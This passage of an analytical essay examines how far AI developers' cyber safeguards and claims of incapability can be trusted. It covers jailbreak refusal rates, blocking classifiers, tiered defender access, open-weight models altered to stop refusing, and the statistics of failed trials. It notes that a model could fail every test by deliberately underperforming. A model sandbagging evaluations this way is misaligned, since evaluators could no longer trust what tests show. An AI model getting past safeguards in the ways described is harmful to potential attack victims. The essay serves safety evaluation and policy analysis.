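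A more thorough filter would remove more of the skill, but also much of what customers pay for and defenders need. Removing only narrow areas of knowledge might be more practical. Few customers need detailed knowledge of the equipment that runs power stations, for example, so a developer could leave it out without making the model much less useful. An attacker might supply the missing knowledge by giving the model the manuals, but a model that has to learn an unfamiliar system during an attack would probably be slower and make more mistakes.

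Distillation can also invalidate the other claims, because a second model trained on the first model's outputs may acquire its skill without its safeguards. The first model's hidden reasoning is especially useful for this training. OpenAI reports that automated attackers recovered such reasoning in 54% of attempts against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards and in 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. Protecting the reasoning slows the transfer of skill but does not stop it, because every customer can still see the model's ordinary answers.

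### How much refusals prove

OpenAI reports that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These tests measure how often a model refuses to help an attacker, not how well it can hack. OpenAI rated Astra Critical for its hacking skill.

The rates come from fixed jailbreak tests in OpenAI's system card, not from everyday use. Other AI models wrote the prompts to get past earlier GPT models, so a low score for an older model is expected. Half the prompts came from models that OpenAI kept out of Astra's training, which makes it less likely that Astra had merely learned to recognise their style. OpenAI also ran the tests without its separate blocking system, so the full product should be harder to attack.

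An attacker can try more than once. If every request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past Astra's refusals, at least one of ten requests would get past them about 59% of the time, and at least one of 26 about 90% of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because a prompt that fails once will often fail again. An answer that isn't a refusal may also be useless to the attacker. OpenAI also runs a harder test, in which an attacking model adapts to Astra's replies and Astra passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of *n* attempts.

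A model's refusals can also weaken from one version to the next. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by thezvi, quotes OpenAI as saying that it adjusted the refusals of both new models after their resistance to jailbreaks declined. In biology, SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that an early variant rarely refused requests for help evading screening when OpenAI's separate classifiers were off. Versions with the full production safeguards refused every time. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all of these requests on its own. Someone who had tested only the versions with full safeguards would have wrongly attributed the earlier refusals to the model.

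### Blocking by a separate system

OpenAI says Astra's blocking system uses a fast classifier to find messages about sensitive subjects and pass them to a second model, which judges whether an answer is too dangerous to send. In higher-risk uses, OpenAI says, other classifiers monitor patterns inside Astra while it writes and can pause the answer for a check.

OpenAI thinks that some universal jailbreaks, which work on many different requests, probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make them hard to find. One part of its automated search for jailbreaks used about 200,000 hours of computing on powerful chips. The searches found new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. These results suggest that jailbreaks are hard to find,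 but a criminal group may search for longer than a company hired for a few weeks.

A blocking system can also fail without an attacker. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers did not run on contractors' chats between May 2025 and April 2026. Testing the classifiers on the ordinary product would not have revealed this, because the problem was which chats they ran on.

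Anthropic's Fable 5 blocks some high-risk cyber requests and sends the user to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). This protection depends partly on how much harm the weaker model could do. Every case of misuse in Anthropic's September report involved Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, so models below the top of the range are evidently useful to attackers.

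### The same model at different levels of access

Developers also give some customers more access than others. OpenAI offers GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, with more precise ones for verified defenders, and in a more permissive version for specialised work such as authorised penetration testing. Anthropic revised its own programme in October 2026. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude's cyber restrictions for verified defenders* describes three tiers:

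- Defense Access is for people who investigate incidents, analyse malware and check vulnerabilities. Some individual researchers qualify.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on systems, and only organisations can get it. Actions that could cause physical harm or widespread disruption remain blocked.
- Specialized Access has the fewest blocks and is for verified organisations that test systems such as power grids and interbank transfers. Anthropic reviews these applicants together with the US government.

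Anthropic tested how well the tiers work by running Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of the ten long simulated attacks in CyScenarioBench.

| Access | Trials blocked | Trials completed |
|---|---|---|
| No special access | 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46, at some point | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 | 34 |

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) adds that the model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, almost the same as the red-team result of 34 out of 50. The model and the tasks were the same at every tier, so the zero in the top row must come from the safeguards. Opus 5.5 could complete about two-thirds of the trials, but ordinary users couldn't use that ability. Only the 16 failures in the red-team tier are evidence of the limits of the model's ability.

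At the defence tier, the safeguards prevented roughly 30 of the 34 successes otherwise expected, or 88%. The result for ordinary users is less reassuring than it looks, because a criminal would try to hide the purpose of a task, which is presumably stated openly in the benchmark.

OpenAI reports the same pattern. Under Daybreak Blue, its programme for defenders, Astra's completion rate for creating test exploits rises from 2.4% to 92%, and the rate for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, rises from 5% to 90%. A customer who saw only the lower figures might think Astra was slightly worse at creating exploits than GPT-5.6 Sol.

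Access controls also become harder to maintain as more people pass the vetting. Suppose 1,000 organisations have access and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year that a criminal takes over its account. The chance that criminals take over at least one account within a year is then 63%. Monitoring can limit what the criminal does next. Anthropic requires members of its programme to let it retain data for monitoring, but exempts some organisations.

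### Open-weight models

Refusals, blocking systems and vetting all depend on the developer's control of the model. Once a developer publishes the parameters, it can't monitor every copy, ban a user or withdraw the model. Users can also alter an open-weight model so that it rarely refuses but keeps most of its capability. ITmedia's *「AIで攻撃」が現実味を増す中で 「GLM-5.3」が示したオープンウエートモデルの危うさ* reports that Anthropic found this with the Chinese model GLM-5.3. For open-weight models, protection lasts only if one of the two claims about missing skill is true.

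AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in cyber capability, down from mostly six to ten months in 2025. AISI measures the gap by finding a closed model with a similar score and comparing release dates. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the longer cyber ranges it only matched Opus 4.5, released seven months earlier. AISI places less weight on the ranges because it has few of them. It also made no special effort to maximize the open-weight models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller.

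Barry estimates the lag at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, based on a cyber capability index from the research group Epoch AI and the newer GLM-5.3. The two estimates overlap, although they use different tests and models.

AISI warned that it couldn't predict from its estimate whether open-weight models would repeat the large jump that Claude Mythos Preview made in April 2026. By September, GLM-5.3 had nearly done so on one benchmark, ExploitBench. ITmedia reports that GLM-5.3 produced full exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview, a difference small enough to be due to chance. On another test, GLM-5.3 took control of 4% of the target programs and Mythos Preview 6%.

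The lag limits how long a safeguard on a closed model can keep a skill away from attackers. If the logistics gang can't get past the safeguards on this year's best hosted model, it may be able to run a similar model on its own computers within about half a year. Even if the safeguards only delay the gang, defenders can use those months to search their own software for flaws with the closed model.

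### What a run of failures can prove

A developer who claims incapability has to rely on failed attempts, and these always leave room for a small chance of success. If a model succeeds with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of no success in *n* trials is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the failures at 95% confidence:

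*p* = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/*n*</sup>.

For 50 trials the result is 5.8%, so a model that failed all 50 may still have a true success rate of about 6%. A convenient approximation is 3/*n*.

Attackers can turn a small rate into a likely success by trying repeatedly. The table assumes independent attempts.

| True success rate | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 50 attempts | In 200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
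| 5.8% | 45% | 95% | Over 99% |
| 1% | 10% | 39% | 87% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% | 18% |

Murray and colleagues estimated that one ransomware group makes about 200 attempts a year. To rule out a success rate above 0.1% with 95% confidence, a tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row. Help Net Security reported that a typical run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy cost $168, so 3,000 runs would cost about $500,000. A large developer could afford that, but the runs would test only one task on one network.

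Trying ten tasks five times each gives fewer than 50 independent trials, because a model that lacks knowledge a task requires will probably fail all five attempts. If the five attempts at each task always have the same result, the tester has only ten independent observations, and the true success rate could be as high as 26% even if every attempt fails. If the correlation between attempts at the same task is 0.5, the 50 trials are equivalent to about 17 independent ones, and the true rate could still be as high as about 16%.

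These limits assume that the tasks are a fair sample of what an attacker would try, which they rarely are. A tester has to choose targets in advance, while an attacker can search for the one company in a thousand with a forgotten server. For the Opus 5.5 trials without special access, the same calculation gives a limit of somewhere between 6% and 26% on how often the safeguards would let similar requests through. It gives no limit on the model's skill, because the safeguards stopped every trial before Opus 5.5 could attempt the task.

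More trials don't help show that a model is incapable if they all share a weakness. Help Net Security reports AISI's warning that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve its results on Zero Energy. AISI also didn't measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Repeated failures by a model working alone would be weak evidence of what it could do with a skilled partner. A model could also fail every trial by deliberately underperforming.

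### Can anyone prove that a model is below an undefined bar?

Even unlimited testing would leave a further problem:

1. To prove that a model is below a bar, someone has to define the bar.
2. The bar for a catastrophic cyberattack isn't well defined.
3. A proof that a model is below it is therefore incomplete.

The second step has strong support. The logistics attack can be counted as costing $300 million or $1.2 billion, and as one attack or three, and OpenAI's Critical level doesn't define "many". So two honest testers could agree on everything a model did in a test and still disagree about whether it was capable of causing a catastrophe.

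One answer is to define a model as incapable if it can't complete a particular cyber range within 100 million tokens and without human help. The argument no longer applies, because this bar is clear and other testers can check the result. But the definition covers only performance on the range. To claim that the model can't contribute to $1 billion of damage, a developer would also need to show that no model below the bar could do so, and estimates of how performance on the range relates to damage can be wrong by a factor of ten or more.

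The argument is also about proof, which people rarely need before they act. Engineers approve bridges and doctors prescribe drugs on evidence that leaves some doubt. A developer can reasonably conclude that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe and release it, but can't claim to have shown that the model is incapable of causing one.

A better reply is that a model can still be cleared if its abilities fall far below any plausible threshold for a catastrophic attack. If it can't carry out an attack that meets even the lowest reasonable threshold, it can't carry out one that meets a higher threshold either, so nobody has to settle which is right. This reply is logically sound, and it works for many systems, such as models that only translate menus or sort photographs.

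The lowest reasonable definition of a catastrophic attack sets a low bar. Suppose the threshold is $500 million of damage, including all losses to customers and suppliers and from every wave of a campaign, and that any material help to a human gang counts. NotPetya did far more damage than that, partly by using a public exploit, so under this definition a model may be dangerous if it helps a moderately skilled gang exploit known flaws faster and against more companies. Most good coding models can probably do some of that. Using this definition, we could therefore show that weak and specialised models are incapable of a catastrophic attack, but we could show this for few of the general-purpose models that legislators and developers worry about.

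A developer can make the lowest definition harder to meet by counting only uplift, the help a model adds beyond what is already available. Uplift is close to zero if anyone can already download a stronger model. Low uplift is a good reason to allow a release, but it isn't evidence that the model is incapable of a catastrophic attack. OpenAI's comparison between gpt-oss and o3 doesn't establish low uplift, because o3 was a hosted model with safeguards, whereas anyone can run and alter a copy of gpt-oss. o3's rating below High also doesn't show that it could never help someone cause $500 million of damage, because the High threshold refers to automated operations and hardened targets, not to an amount of damage.

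"Far below" also requires judging the distance, which experts have recently misjudged. After two models solved Zero Energy, AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected it to remain unsolved "for a lot longer", according to Engadget. A hosted model's developer can leave a wide margin, retest when better tools appear and withdraw the model if the margin shrinks. Developers can't recall an open-weight model, so its margin has to be wide enough to cover whatever other people later add to the model.
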